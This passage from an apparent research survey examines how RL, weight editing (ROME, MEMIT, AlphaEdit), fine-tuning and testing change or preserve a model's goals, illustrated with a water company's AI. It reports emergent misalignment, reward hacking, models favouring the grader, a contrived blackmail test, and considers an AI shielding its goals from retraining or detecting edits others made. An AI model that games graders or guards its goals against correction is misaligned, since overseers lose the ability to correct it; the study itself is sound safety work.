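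*Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* (Soligo, Turner and colleagues, 2025) argues that training finds the broad lesson before the narrow one, even though every example concerned code. One possible reason is that a single broad change, such as becoming malicious, accounts for every example, while a narrow change also has to encode when it applies. Feng and colleagues gave a similar explanation of why students of a cat-loving teacher learn to like cats.

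Later experiments produced the effect with reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by cheating. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites studies from 2025 in which training on obvious reward hacks also made models misbehave on unrelated prompts. Inoculation prompting, a partial remedy, changes the instructions during training to permit the behavior that earns the reward, so training is less likely to teach the model to defy instructions. A 2026 study found that this can still have unwanted effects.

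Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* reports that traits often survive when developers filter out the training examples that display them. The team examined three traits that Gemini acquired from supervised fine-tuning: expressing negative emotions, getting confused about the date, and resorting to blackmail in a highly contrived test.

Good behavior can spread in the same way. OpenAI reported in 2026 that RL on realistic scenarios calling for traits such as truthfulness improved models on several broader alignment tests. Samyani and Jozdien repeated the experiment in *Beneficial Trait RL* (2026) on GPT-OSS-20B, an open model with about 20 billion weights. After 100 training steps, the model did better in areas the training had not covered and was harder to corrupt by asking it to play a malicious character. The results were much weaker on two other models.

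A small lesson that seems local could therefore affect the water company's AI more than a large one. If the AI learned from one district's records to report repairs that crews had not made, it might become less honest in general.

### Siding with the grader

RL can also change which people or systems a model tries to satisfy. During training, a program called the grader scores the model's answers. A model that does what its developers want behaves the same as one that does whatever the grader rewards, as long as the grader rewards what the developers want. To tell the two apart, Højmark and colleagues changed what models believed about the grader.

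Researchers took versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during an RL run that aimed to improve its capabilities and included no safety training. They fine-tuned two copies of each version on thousands of invented memos, articles and papers. The first copy's documents described a grader that rewarded finishing tasks by any means and OpenAI leaders who valued honesty. In the second copy's documents, the grader rewarded honesty and the leaders valued finishing tasks by any means. The researchers then gave both copies a programming task that they could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

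| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% |

The late version's behavior depended far more on what it believed the grader wanted. When it believed the grader rewarded honesty, it was the more honest of the two, so a safety test that gave it this impression would have made it look as if RL had improved its values.

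The same trend appeared in choices with no moral content, such as which kind of quotation marks to use in code. Across 14 sets of programming tasks, the grader's influence relative to that of users and developers tended to grow during the run, while the balance between other parties changed little. Training a different model, gpt-oss-120b, to hack rewards increased its average shift toward the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points.

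To check their method, the researchers trained models to please a known party (the grader, users or OpenAI's leaders), and the method identified the right one each time. But they tested only programming tasks, and a model might try to please the grader there and not in ordinary conversation. As a side effect, both sets of invented documents made the early version break fewer promises, perhaps because they discussed honesty so much.

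These results seem to conflict with Google DeepMind's finding that Gemini behaves much the same with or without RL, but the models, training and measurements differ. The Gemini tests recorded how often each model misbehaved, not whether its behavior would change if it believed the grader wanted something else. The o3 results also give an AI that wants to keep its goals less reason to rely on *RL's Razor*, since RL that preserves a model's old skills may still change whose wishes it follows.

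Asking a model whom it serves would not be conclusive. In one of Højmark and colleagues' examples, a model reasoned that it should side with users because graders would reward that answer. More generally, a model may behave during training in whatever way it expects will prevent changes to its values.

### How unrewarded traits spread

A trait can become more common during RL even though nobody rewards it. Suppose the water company's AI is rewarded for fixing leaks, and 40 of the 100 repair plans it writes favor old pipes. Those plans succeed more often than the others, with 30 of the 40 working compared with 30 of the other 60. If training makes the AI imitate only its successful plans, the share that favor old pipes rises from 40 to 50 percent.

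The Price equation, from evolutionary biology, describes this kind of change. In its simplest form,

change in the trait's average = Cov(w, z) / average of w

where z is 1 for plans with the trait and 0 for the rest, w is how strongly training favors each plan, and Cov is the covariance, which is positive when the two tend to rise together. Here, w is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. The covariance is 0.30 − 0.60 × 0.40 = 0.06, and dividing it by the average success rate of 0.60 gives the increase of 10 percentage points.

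*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tests this equation on GRPO. In a simple simulation, the researchers kept the reward the same and varied its correlation with an unrewarded trait. The trait became more common when the correlation was positive and less common when it was negative. A trait that never appeared in any response could not spread, just as GRPO could not teach Liu and colleagues' models an answer they never gave.

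How common a trait is at the start also matters. If only 1 of the AI's 100 plans had favored old pipes, with the same chances of success, the share would have risen to just 1.5 percent. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* calls this kind of pattern rich-get-richer and uses it to argue that developers should study what a model is like before RL begins.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij, Schindler et al., 2026) develops a more general framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, for measuring the pressures that make traits spread. The framework predicts that more varied training, with the same amount of computing, favors strategies that work across many environments, such as trying to work out what the grader will reward.

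Training on more kinds of task favors general strategies over narrow habits. If an AI trains for 1,000 steps spread evenly over 10 kinds of task, a habit that helps with only one kind is reinforced for about 100 steps, while a strategy that helps with all of them is reinforced for all 1,000. With 100 kinds of task, the habit is reinforced for only about 10 steps and the strategy still for 1,000. *Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion in a mathematical model, where reward-seeking comes to dominate if the tasks are varied enough, even if it is very rare at first.

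This complicates a common remedy for goal misgeneralization, training on more varied situations. If the water company's AI trained in districts where the old pipes were sound, it would be less likely to mistake old pipes for leaking ones. But if it trained on hundreds of unrelated jobs, it might learn to look for whatever earned a high score in each, and ignore leaks when nobody was measuring them.

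## Editing chosen weights directly

Weight editing is meant to change one of a network's outputs without broad side effects like emergent misalignment. If this works, an AI could correct its mistakes one at a time while keeping its goals. Most experiments edit facts, because it is easy to check whether the network gives the new answer.

### One edit from start to finish

Meng and colleagues illustrate ROME with an edit that changes a model's stored location for the Space Needle, a tower in Seattle, to Paris. They worked mainly with GPT-2 XL, a language model with 1.5 billion weights.

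Causal tracing, the method used to choose which layer to edit, runs the network three times. In the first run, the network processes "The Space Needle is in downtown" and predicts "Seattle". In the second run, random noise distorts the tower's name, and the network usually stops predicting "Seattle". The third run keeps the noise but restores one internal result from the first run. If "Seattle" becomes likely again, that result carried information about where the tower is.

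Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single result in the middle of the network, at the end of the subject's name, recovered up to 8.7 points. Feed-forward layers, which process each word separately, contributed much more to this recovery than attention, which moves information between words. Meng and colleagues therefore edited a feed-forward layer in the middle of the network.

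The edit formula also needs an input pattern k and a desired output v. To get k, the researchers placed 50 short random openings before the name "Space Needle" and averaged the layer's inputs at the end of the name, so that the edit would not depend on one sentence. They found v with the gradient search described earlier, which used the phrase "Space Needle is a" to check that the network would still describe a tower. The formula then gave a new version of one matrix, which holds about 0.7 percent of the network's weights.

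An edit fails if the network gives the new answer only for one exact wording, or if it also wrongly places other landmarks in Paris. To test for both failures, the team built CounterFact, a set of 21,919 false statements with rephrasings and questions about similar subjects. The table shows how often GPT-2 XL gave the wanted answer a higher probability than the alternative. For similar subjects, the wanted answer is the original, correct one.

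| Method | New fact | New fact, rephrased | Similar subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| Fine-tuning one layer, with a limit on weight changes | 99.1% | 48.7% | 70.3% |
| ROME | 100.0% | 96.4% | 75.4% |

Fine-tuning taught the network the new facts, but the network also applied them to similar subjects. Limiting the weight changes reduced this problem, but then the new fact often failed to carry over to other wordings. ROME did well at teaching the facts, carrying them over to other wordings, and keeping them from spreading to similar subjects.

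The new facts also affected longer passages. After an edit that changed Pierre Curie from a physicist to a doctor, the model wrote that he had worked with the surgeon Joseph Lister and invented the first vaccine. It described another physicist, Robert Millikan, as it had before. The made-up details about Curie fit the edit, but they show that an edited model fills in details that nobody gave it. Volunteers found ROME's text more consistent with the new fact than text from the limited fine-tuning, but somewhat less fluent.

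### What a successful edit leaves undone

A ROME edit changes a fact in only one direction. Meng and colleagues found that the network stores "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" separately from "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle", so changing both takes two edits. If an engineer edits the water company's AI to correct its record of the Mill Street main from iron to plastic, the AI might answer questions about Mill Street correctly but still leave that main off a list of plastic mains.

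A goal has many more implications than a pipe's material. After a similar edit to a goal, a network might describe the new goal when asked about it but keep acting on the old one elsewhere.

Even the edited answer may be less reliable than early tests suggested. For *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) collected ordinary questions that language models had answered wrongly and used six methods to correct one answer at a time. The success rate was about 96 percent in earlier tests, but under realistic conditions the methods averaged 38.5 percent on a Llama 2 model. A corrected version of ROME succeeded 58.5 percent of the time and a fine-tuning method 61.1 percent.

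Two features of the earlier tests explain most of the gap. The test software used teacher forcing, which means it supplied the correct earlier words of an answer at each step, so one mistake couldn't lead to another. It also cut each answer off at the length of the correct one. When the researchers let a Llama 3 model finish its answers naturally and changed nothing else, ROME's success rate fell from 95.4 to 47.8 percent.

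The edited models often began with the right answer and then went wrong. One named Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen as the first winner of the Nobel Prize in physics, then repeated the name over and over. Another gave April 1st as the date of April Fools' Day, then added that it ends at noon on April 2nd. An editor who checked only the first few words would have counted both edits as successes.

### Many edits in one network

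An AI that improved itself by editing its weights would need to make many changes. MEMIT, an editor built to make many changes, spreads them over several layers. Fang and colleagues later introduced AlphaEdit, which is also designed to keep edits from disturbing the knowledge already stored in the network.

ROME keeps the average disturbance to typical inputs small. AlphaEdit aims to reduce it to zero for a chosen set of inputs. Let the columns of a matrix K₀ be the layer's inputs for the knowledge to preserve. The editor calculates a matrix P that removes everything in the directions of those inputs, so that PK₀ = 0. If Δ is the change to the weights, AlphaEdit adds ΔP instead, which gives

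(W + ΔP)K₀ = WK₀

For example, let W be the two-by-two identity matrix, and suppose the input to preserve is (1, 0). The new fact requires the layer to output (1, 2) instead of (1, 1) for the input (1, 1). Adding the column (0, 1) times the row (0, 1) to W does this and leaves the output for (1, 0) unchanged. A training step that produced the same new output would add the column (0, 1) times the row (0.5, 0.5), which also changes the output for (1, 0) to (1, 0.5).

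The method requires directions that the inputs in K₀ don't cover. If they covered every direction, P would be zero and no edit would be possible. Real inputs usually vary at least slightly in every direction, so an editor has to treat the directions with the least variation as unused, which makes the protection of existing knowledge approximate.

*Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing* tested AlphaEdit with 3,000 edits to each of three models. On Llama 3, 64.5 percent of the edits worked, and the average score on five general tests fell from 57.3 to 54.7. With MEMIT, 26.2 percent of the edits to the same model worked, and the general score fell to 25.7. But on Mistral, only 3.3 percent of AlphaEdit's edits worked, and the general score fell from 44.8 to 15.1. The results on Qwen were just as poor. AlphaEdit's guarantee, which covers a set of inputs in one layer, therefore did not reliably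 protect the whole network.

Yang and colleagues made 1,000 edits one after another in each of three models. On average, their six methods succeeded 9.3 percent of the time. ROME succeeded 0.1 percent of the time in every model, although its single edits had worked 55 to 69 percent of the time. The average score for preserving unrelated knowledge was 21.3 percent. Most of that came from GRACE, which preserved everything because it keeps its edits outside the original weights. However, at most 2.2 percent of GRACE's edits worked. Without GRACE, the average preservation score would have been about 4 percent.

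The team also tracked MEMIT through five successive batches of 20 edits. The first batch initially worked well, but each later batch damaged it, and the later batches were less successful even when first applied. ROME's formula protects typical inputs but not earlier edits. An AI that corrected itself every day could therefore lose last month's corrections and much of its earlier knowledge.

### Where a fact is and where to edit it

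Causal tracing is meant to find where a network keeps a fact, which seems the natural place to change it. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested this assumption on 652 facts in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, by tracing each fact and trying to edit it at nine different layers.

Edits were no more successful at the layers where tracing had located the fact than at other layers. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7 percent of the variation in ROME's success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8 percent. At the layer ROME normally uses, edits worked slightly less well for facts that tracing had located there.

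ROME's average score was above 96 percent at every layer except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain. But the researchers also tried other editing methods and tasks, such as erasing or strengthening a fact. In those tests, the choice of layer explained 58.5 percent of the variation on average, and tracing still added at most 3.2 percentage points.

Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit can work in a layer that didn't store the original fact because each layer adds its output to a running total, so a change in one layer can override what the others contribute. Suppose two middle layers add 4 and 3 to the score for "Seattle". An editor can give "Paris" a higher score by adding 8 to it in another layer, even one that held nothing about the tower.

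If this is right, a successful edit doesn't show that the edited layer held the original fact. The contributions to "Seattle" may also remain in the weights and could produce that answer again if something weakens the edit. The experiments used short English statements and two fairly small models, so other kinds of knowledge could behave differently. Still, an AI that located one of its goals with a method like causal tracing could not assume that this was the best place to change the goal, or the only place it needed to protect.

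### Fine-tuning as an editing method

Fine-tuning's poor record as an editing method came largely from how researchers had used it. *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing*, which shares authors with *The Mirage of Model Editing*, found that editing studies usually trained a network on one fact until it had learned it, then moved to the next without returning to earlier ones, so later facts overwrote them. Ordinary training goes through all the examples many times. Editing 1,000 facts this way raised one method's success rate from 75.3 to 99.7 percent in Llama 3 and from 41.1 to 100 percent in Mistral. Training on several facts at each step then reduced the damage to general abilities.

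The researchers also compared 160 places to train in Llama 3, each a single layer or part of one. The model could learn the new facts almost perfectly at nearly all of them, which agrees with what Hase and colleagues found. The choice of place had more effect on the model's answers to rephrased questions and on its general abilities. Training the whole network worked less well than training one part of it.

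Their final method trains one matrix or one layer. About 99 percent of 3,000 edits worked in each of the three models. The general score fell by 0.2 points in Llama 3 and 2.1 in Mistral, where AlphaEdit had caused a collapse. In a Qwen model with 72 billion weights, 99.8 percent of 100,000 edits worked, and the general score fell from 64.8 to 62.5. But only 57.6 percent carried over to rephrased questions. The method is also a form of replay, because it has to keep the old facts and retrain on them whenever new ones arrive. *Model Editing by Standard Fine-Tuning* (2024) had already reported that slightly modified fine-tuning could match or beat specialized editors at making many edits.

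The method that edits most reliably in these tests is therefore an ordinary training run in a small part of the network. Weight arithmetic crosses the border in the other direction, by treating the result of training as something to add or subtract by hand. Ilharco and colleagues proposed a version called task arithmetic in 2022. If θ₀ stands for the original weights and θ₁ for the weights after fine-tuning, the editor uses

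θ₀ + α(θ₁ − θ₀)

With α = 1, this gives the fine-tuned network. With α = 0.5, it applies half the change, and with α = −1, it moves the weights the opposite way, in the hope of removing whatever the training added. Liu and colleagues used this kind of calculation to halve the last update of models that had switched parties, and Cai and colleagues used it to scale up one part of an RL update.

A network's behavior doesn't necessarily change in proportion to its weights. Suppose a network multiplies its input by a and then by b, both equal to 1, and fine-tuning raises both to 2. The output for an input of 1 rises from 1 to 4. Applying half the change to the original weights makes both 1.5 and the output 2.25, whereas a proportional change would give 2.5. Subtracting the full change from the original weights makes both zero, so the output is 0 instead of the proportional −2. Someone using weight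 arithmetic still has to test the result, as after any other training.

### Whether edits survive later training

An AI that edits itself will probably also train further at some point. *Retention analysis of edited knowledge after fine-tuning* (2025) edited facts in GPT-2 XL with ROME and MEMIT, then fine-tuned the model on four kinds of task. After editing, the model kept about 80 percent of its original facts, and fine-tuning hardly changed this. It kept a smaller share of the edited facts than of its original ones.

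*Can Fine-Tuning Erase Your Edits?* (2025) found that training all the weights damaged many more edits than LoRA did. The paper suggests that AlphaEdit's changes may be especially fragile. AlphaEdit protects the network's other knowledge by making changes in directions that this knowledge hardly uses, so later training can overwrite those changes without making anything else worse.

Fine-tuning can also make failed edits work. After 1,000 MEMIT edits to GPT-2 XL, fine-tuning the whole model on unrelated common-sense questions raised the edits' success rate by 3.37 percentage points.

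The loss of edited facts resembles a result from Ji and colleagues, who found that models lost the effects of safety training before they lost pretrained behavior. If the water company's AI edited its weights to install a safeguard for its goals, the next round of fine-tuning might remove the safeguard and leave older habits in place.

A ROME edit can also leave detectable traces in the weights. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) describes how the rank-one form of the change can help an investigator identify the edited layer and the kind of fact involved. An AI could use such a method to look for edits that others had made to it, at least if they used ROME.

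### Editing ethical choices

Researchers have applied the same methods to behavior closer to goals. *Model Editing as a Double-Edged Sword* (2025) edited the ethical behavior of language-model agents, which take actions as well as answer questions. Its test scenarios range from simple to complex and ambiguous. Edits could steer an agent toward a chosen behavior in one scenario or shift its moral choices much more widely, toward either kindness or harm.

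The wider shifts mean that editing, like fine-tuning, can change an agent's general character. This is useful to someone who wants a broad change, but otherwise it is a serious side effect. An AI adjusting one ethical decision would need to check many unrelated ones.

*CounterMoral* (2026) edits a moral judgment much as if it were a fact about an action. With ROME, it takes k from the end of the phrase that describes the action, whereas Meng and colleagues took it from the end of a name. It edits a default layer and skips causal tracing.

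This approach changes the judgment that a network attaches to certain words. Suppose developers edited the water company's AI to judge "delaying a repair at the hospital" as acceptable. The AI might then defend such delays in conversation, but its daily work is ranking pipes, and that phrase may never appear in its input. Since factual edits work in only one direction, there is reason to doubt that changing the AI's judgment would automatically change its decisions. A study that edits agents and observes their actions therefore gives better evidence about goals than one that edits stated judgments.

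Yang and colleagues found that one factual edit did little harm to unrelated knowledge, and that severe harm appeared only after many. If ethical edits damage other abilities in the same way, someone who corrected an agent's conduct one scenario at a time might not see a problem for a while.

### Whether a goal has a location

An AI would need to know which weights produce a goal to protect that goal from training or change it by editing them. Salib assumes that the AI could not find this out. Work published in late 2026 suggests that the inside of a network is easier to understand than many researchers had believed.

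Much of this work concerns neurons, the individual units in a feed-forward layer. A neuron computes one number, its activation, multiplies it by a fixed column of weights, and adds the result to the running total that passes through the network. Doubling the neuron's column is a rank-one update, so changing one neuron's effect is a simple weight edit.

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, estimates that roughly 90 percent of neurons in the model Qwen3-32B have one main job, counting positive and negative activations separately. About 7 percent have two related jobs. Cammarata therefore disagrees with the view, common for years, that networks pack many unrelated concepts into each neuron, but warns that the estimate depends on how one treats weak activations and what one counts as a single job. *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity*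 makes a similar point about tests, since a neuron can pass one test for having a single meaning and fail another.

Even if we knew what each neuron did, a goal that depended on a great many of them would have no specific location. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) switched off the weakest 92.2 percent of neuron activations in the specialized "expert" parts of another model, and its prediction error rose by only 2.9 percent. In a reply, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) counted how many neurons models of different sizes need for each word or word fragment if the same rise in error is allowed. The number grew from about 14,000 in the smallest Gemma 3 model to about 286,000 in the largest, although the share of each model's neurons fell. Individual computations may use fewer neurons. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in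 the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that neurons describe these computations about as compactly as the specially trained features researchers had used instead.

Anthropic's research suggests that a fact is spread across many neurons, but that those neurons can still be interpreted. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, most of which represented related concepts. A neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent of cases or fewer. But the same neuron can contribute to different facts at different times. For example, one neuron in a Llama model promotes the word "John" both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. An editor who silenced that neuron to remove one fact could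 weaken the other.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026) reports that using neurons to change behavior worked about as well as steering methods that need training. Neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviors that fine-tuning had added. In one case study, fine-tuning reused functions that neurons had acquired in pretraining. A new goal may therefore use many of the same neurons as the old one but be triggered by different situations. Most of the unlearning methods tested in the paper appeared to hide dangerous knowledge without removing it, as Lee and colleagues' experiments with Korean and arithmetic also suggest.

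Being able to change a behavior through a neuron doesn't show that the neuron stores it. For the *Neuron Persona Library*, an online project, researchers pushed the activation of each of 442,368 neurons in Qwen3-8B up and then down, asking the model who it was each time. In 34,220 of the 884,736 replies, the answer was someone or something other than an AI, such as a smallpox virus. The researchers used only one question, and their pushes were often very strong and didn't change the model's weights. Strong pushes to many different neurons can probably each override the model's identity without those neurons storing it, much as an edit in one layer can override a fact that the network keeps in others.

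A goal may be harder to locate than the concepts, facts and self-descriptions these studies examined. In the water company's AI, the goal of reducing leaks might depend on neurons that detect signs of a leak, others that predict whether a repair will work, and later layers that weigh the results. Changing any of these could change which pipes the AI chooses. Freezing the weights of a "leak" neuron would not be enough to protect the goal, because further training could change what activates the neuron or how later layers use its output.

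### Few changed weights and few changed behaviors

Editing can badly damage a network's knowledge even when it changes few of its weights. ROME makes every edit to a network in the same matrix, so the same small share of weights differs from the original after a thousand edits as after one. A single edit did little harm to unrelated knowledge, but after 1,000 edits, ROME's score for preserving it was at most 2.8 percent in any of the three models that Yang and colleagues tested.

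An edit can also change many weights without changing any outputs, as when it swaps hidden units. How much an edit affects behavior depends on which inputs it acts on, how strongly, and what later layers do with the result.

Even the number of changed behaviors can be a misleading sign of whether a goal has changed. Suppose an engineer corrects the recorded age of the pipes in one district. Because crews are limited, the AI may then rank pipes differently in every district, although it still aims to reduce leaks. But an edit that made it value old pipes for their own sake might change almost none of its rankings if the oldest pipes also leaked most.

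## Checking whether goals survived, after one change and after many

Behavioral tests can be used after any of the four procedures because they require only a network's outputs, but they give little information about how the network will behave in situations unlike those tested. For example, tests in ordinary districts could miss a new preference for old pipes in the water company's AI.

### What a clean test result shows

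Suppose engineers give the changed AI 3,000 independent test cases, and none of its choices conflicts with the old goal. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^3000, which is 5 percent when p is about 0.001. So at 95 percent confidence, the test rules out only failure rates above about 1 in 1,000. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, a 2026 paper, multiplies the failure rate by the number of uses to estimate the number of failures. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, a million decisions would include about 1,000 failures. This estimate assumes that future cases resemble the test cases. If no test case involved a severe drought, the tests don't measure how often the AI would fail in one.

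A test that finds no failures is weaker evidence when failures are rare. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) considers a test of 520 prompts that finds no harmful answers. This result is about 14 times as likely if the true rate of harmful answers is 1 in 200 as it is if the rate is 1 in 100, so it is good evidence for the lower rate. But it is only about 1.3 times as likely if the rate is 1 in 2,000 as it is if the rate is 1 in 1,000, so it barely helps to distinguish those two rates.

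Better-chosen tests can help more than additional ones. Kaur gives the example of a procedure that draws out harmful behavior 90 percent of the time from a dangerous model and 10 percent of the time from a safe one. A single attempt that draws out none is as much evidence of safety as about 4,400 clean prompts in the 1-in-1,000 comparison. A procedure that succeeded 90 percent of the time with both models would provide no evidence. The most useful test cases for the water company's AI are therefore districts where the old pipes are sound, because they would expose a preference for old pipes.

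Engineers may also want to know whether they have missed a whole kind of failure. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) calculates an upper limit on the chance that the next test case will reveal a new kind of failure. The limit remains valid as testing continues, so engineers can stop once it is low enough, with a known risk of stopping too early. The method assumes that test cases are drawn independently from one fixed distribution.

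### Averages and worst cases

Engineers can also run the old and new networks on the same inputs and measure the KL divergence between their outputs. The average can be low even if the outputs changed greatly on a few inputs. If the divergence is 1 on one input in a thousand and 0 on the rest, the average is only 0.001. But a forward KL of 1 could mean that the AI used to protect the hospital's supply every time and now does so only 37 percent of the time.

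In *Certified Behavioral Retention for Continual Adaptation with Held-Out Anchors*, Ariq and Shahid (2026) therefore limit the largest divergence instead of the average. They keep some inputs, called anchors, out of training. After training, they mix the old and new weights in steps of 5 percent and accept the largest share of the change that keeps the divergence within the limit on every anchor. If even the smallest share exceeds the limit, they reject the update.

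The method was tested on a small classifier that recognizes people's activities from phone sensor data and that trained on five groups of people in turn. Ordinary training reached an average accuracy of 93.0 percent and lost 1.01 percentage points to forgetting. With the limit, the classifier forgot nothing but reached only 88.5 percent. Without any updates after the first group, it reached 84.4 percent. The experiment doesn't show how well the method would work on a language model.

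The limit guarantees nothing about inputs other than the anchors unless two further conditions hold. If every relevant input is within a distance ρ of an anchor, and the divergence changes by at most L per unit of distance, then it is at most

ε + Lρ

everywhere, where ε is the limit on the anchors. Ariq and Shahid did not estimate L or ρ. They note that randomly chosen anchors may miss rare hazards, so engineers would have to include a case such as the drought deliberately.

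*SafeAdapt* (2026) calculates a region of weight settings that all meet a safety specification, then keeps further training inside that region, so it doesn't rely on sampling. This gives a stronger guarantee than a test, but someone has to write the specification first. An AI that can't find its own goal among its weights would struggle to write a specification that captured that goal.

### Comparing networks that share weights

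After fine-tuning or a weight edit, each unit in the new network has an obvious counterpart in the old one, so engineers can compare the two part by part. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) used this kind of comparison in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* to work out what a model had learned without seeing its training data.

Researchers ran the original and fine-tuned models on 10,000 texts unrelated to the fine-tuning and averaged the difference in their activations over the first few words. They then translated this average into related words, and also added it to the fine-tuned model's activations to exaggerate the change. For a model that had acquired a preference for cats from training on number sequences, the related words included "cat" and "kitty".

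The researchers gave these results to an AI agent and let it ask both models five questions. The agent identified the broad purpose of the training for 91 percent of 33 fine-tuned models. An agent without the results did so for only 39 percent, even with 50 questions.

The method works much less well on ordinary training. Minder and colleagues found little or no trace of the broad training that turns a model into a chat assistant. Mixing unrelated text into narrow training data also removed most of the trace. They suggest that when every example concerns the same subject, the model learns to represent that subject even when it reads something else. So an AI that found no trace after varied training could not conclude that its goals were unchanged.

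*Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models* (2025) trains an adapter, a small set of additional weights, that enables versions of one base model to answer questions about how fine-tuning changed them. Because the adapter is made for that base model, it would not work on a freshly trained replacement.

### Matching networks trained separately

Two separately trained networks may have equivalent units in different places, like the swapped hidden units that left a network's function unchanged. Suppose W₁ holds the weights into a layer and W₂ the weights out of it. Reordering the layer's units with a permutation matrix P gives

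PW₁ and W₂Pᵀ

A comparison of the weights position by position would then show large differences.

Engineers can try to undo such a reordering with permutation matching. They can run both networks on the same inputs, measure how strongly each unit in one correlates with each unit in the other, and find the one-to-one pairing with the highest total correlation. Suppose unit A1 has a correlation of 0.9 with B1 and 0.8 with B2, while A2 has a correlation of 0.8 with B1 and 0.1 with B2. Pairing A1 with B2 and A2 with B1 gives a total of 1.6. Pairing A1 with B1, its closest match, leaves A2 with B2 and gives a total of only 1.0. Standard algorithms find the best pairing without trying every possible one.

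Even the best pairing can fail to line up two networks that hold the same information. If one network has a unit for a pipe's age and another for its leak rate, while the other has units for their sum and difference, no reordering makes the units match. A unit may also have no counterpart, and some units always remain unpaired when the networks differ in size.

In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) matched learned features instead of units. They trained a program called a crosscoder to reconstruct the activations of two language models from a list of features, some shared and some reserved for one model. Comparing Llama with Qwen, they found a feature for American exceptionalism that only Llama had and one for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party that only Qwen had. Strengthening these features changed the models' answers in the expected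 direction.

One check on whether the shared features corresponded used them to translate a steering vector from Llama to Qwen. The vector made Llama flatter its users, and the translated version had a similar effect on Qwen. But ordinary crosscoders tend to treat features as shared, which can hide differences between models. Crosscoders that reserved some features for each model found more of the real differences in artificial data, but usually more false ones too. An AI could use a feature found in only one model to decide what to test in its successor, but it would still need to check whether that feature affected the successor's choices.

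### Undoing a change

If engineers have stored the change that fine-tuning or an edit made to the weights, they can subtract it to restore the old network, apart from rounding errors. For a rank-one edit, they need to store only one column and one row. A LoRA update is also easy to remove if they have kept it separate from the original weights.

Subtracting an older change is less reliable if the network has trained since. Suppose a network multiplies its input by a and then by b, both equal to 1. An edit raises a to 2, and later training raises b to 1.5 so that an input of 1 gives an output of 3. Subtracting the edit leaves a combination of weights that nobody has tested, and the output is now 1.5, which is neither the original 1 nor the 3 that the later training aimed for.

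Fresh training and distillation into a new network don't change the old weights, so there is no weight change to subtract, and the AI can go back only if someone has kept the old network. Restoring a saved copy is also the safest way to undo fine-tuning or an edit, since it avoids rounding errors and isn't affected by later changes to the weights. As Salib's exchange with a commenter showed, a saved copy helps only if the altered AI isn't the one deciding whether to use it.

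### Small changes that add up

An AI that improves itself many times could lose its goals gradually, even if each new version passes a comparison with the one before. Suppose each round changes 1 percent of its choices, independently of the other rounds. After 50 rounds, about 61 percent of its choices (0.99^50) would never have changed. The real figure could be higher if the same few choices kept changing.

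KL divergence can accumulate even faster. Suppose an AI chooses evenly between two pipes, then chooses the first pipe one percentage point more often in each of 40 rounds, ending at 90 percent. Each version's divergence from the one before is at most 0.0006, and the 40 divergences add up to about 0.011, but the divergence between the original and final versions is 0.51. So limiting each step is not enough, and Ariq and Shahid recommend also comparing new versions with a stable reference.

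Always using the original as the reference has a drawback for skills. *When Validation Stops Learning* (Ma and Wu, 2026) gives the example of a success rate that rises from 0.30 to 0.90 and then falls to 0.26. The last version is within 0.05 of the original, so the comparison would miss the loss of nearly everything the AI had learned. Ma and Wu instead replace the reference with a new version once tests show, with enough confidence, that the new version succeeds at least as often. An AI protecting its goals would also need to keep comparing each new version's choices with the original's, because a newer reference's goals could already have drifted.

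Checking every version can take thousands of tests. Ma and Wu calculated how many paired tests it would take to rule out a drop of more than 5 percentage points if the old and new versions always had the same result. With three comparisons on the first update, a common method needs 4,229 pairs per comparison, while a method that counts disagreements needs 117. With ten comparisons on the eighth update, they need 8,519 and 222. The numbers grow because each additional comparison is another chance to approve a bad update by mistake.

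In a simple simulation of pushing objects, with 2,000 trials available to check each update, the common method approved none of the updates, while the method that needs fewer trials approved 31.6 percent of them. A strict test can therefore preserve an AI's existing behavior by blocking every update, which also prevents the AI from improving.

Training methods meant to protect old behavior can also fail to prevent gradual losses. *Why Constrained Updates Still Forget* (2026) reports that restricting the directions of weight changes helped on average over a series of tasks, but performance on some old tasks still got worse. It recommends checking each task separately.

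### Repeated self-distillation

An AI might also make a series of copies, each learning from the one before. A student rarely matches its teacher exactly, so errors could build up. *Self-Distillation Amplifies Regularization in Hilbert Space* (Mobahi, Farajtabar and Bartlett, 2020) analyzes repeated distillation for a kind of regression in which each student finds the smoothest function that fits its teacher's outputs within a set tolerance.

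The teacher's outputs are a sum of patterns, each with a number d that depends on the training inputs and the measure of smoothness. Each round multiplies a pattern's strength by

d / (d + c)

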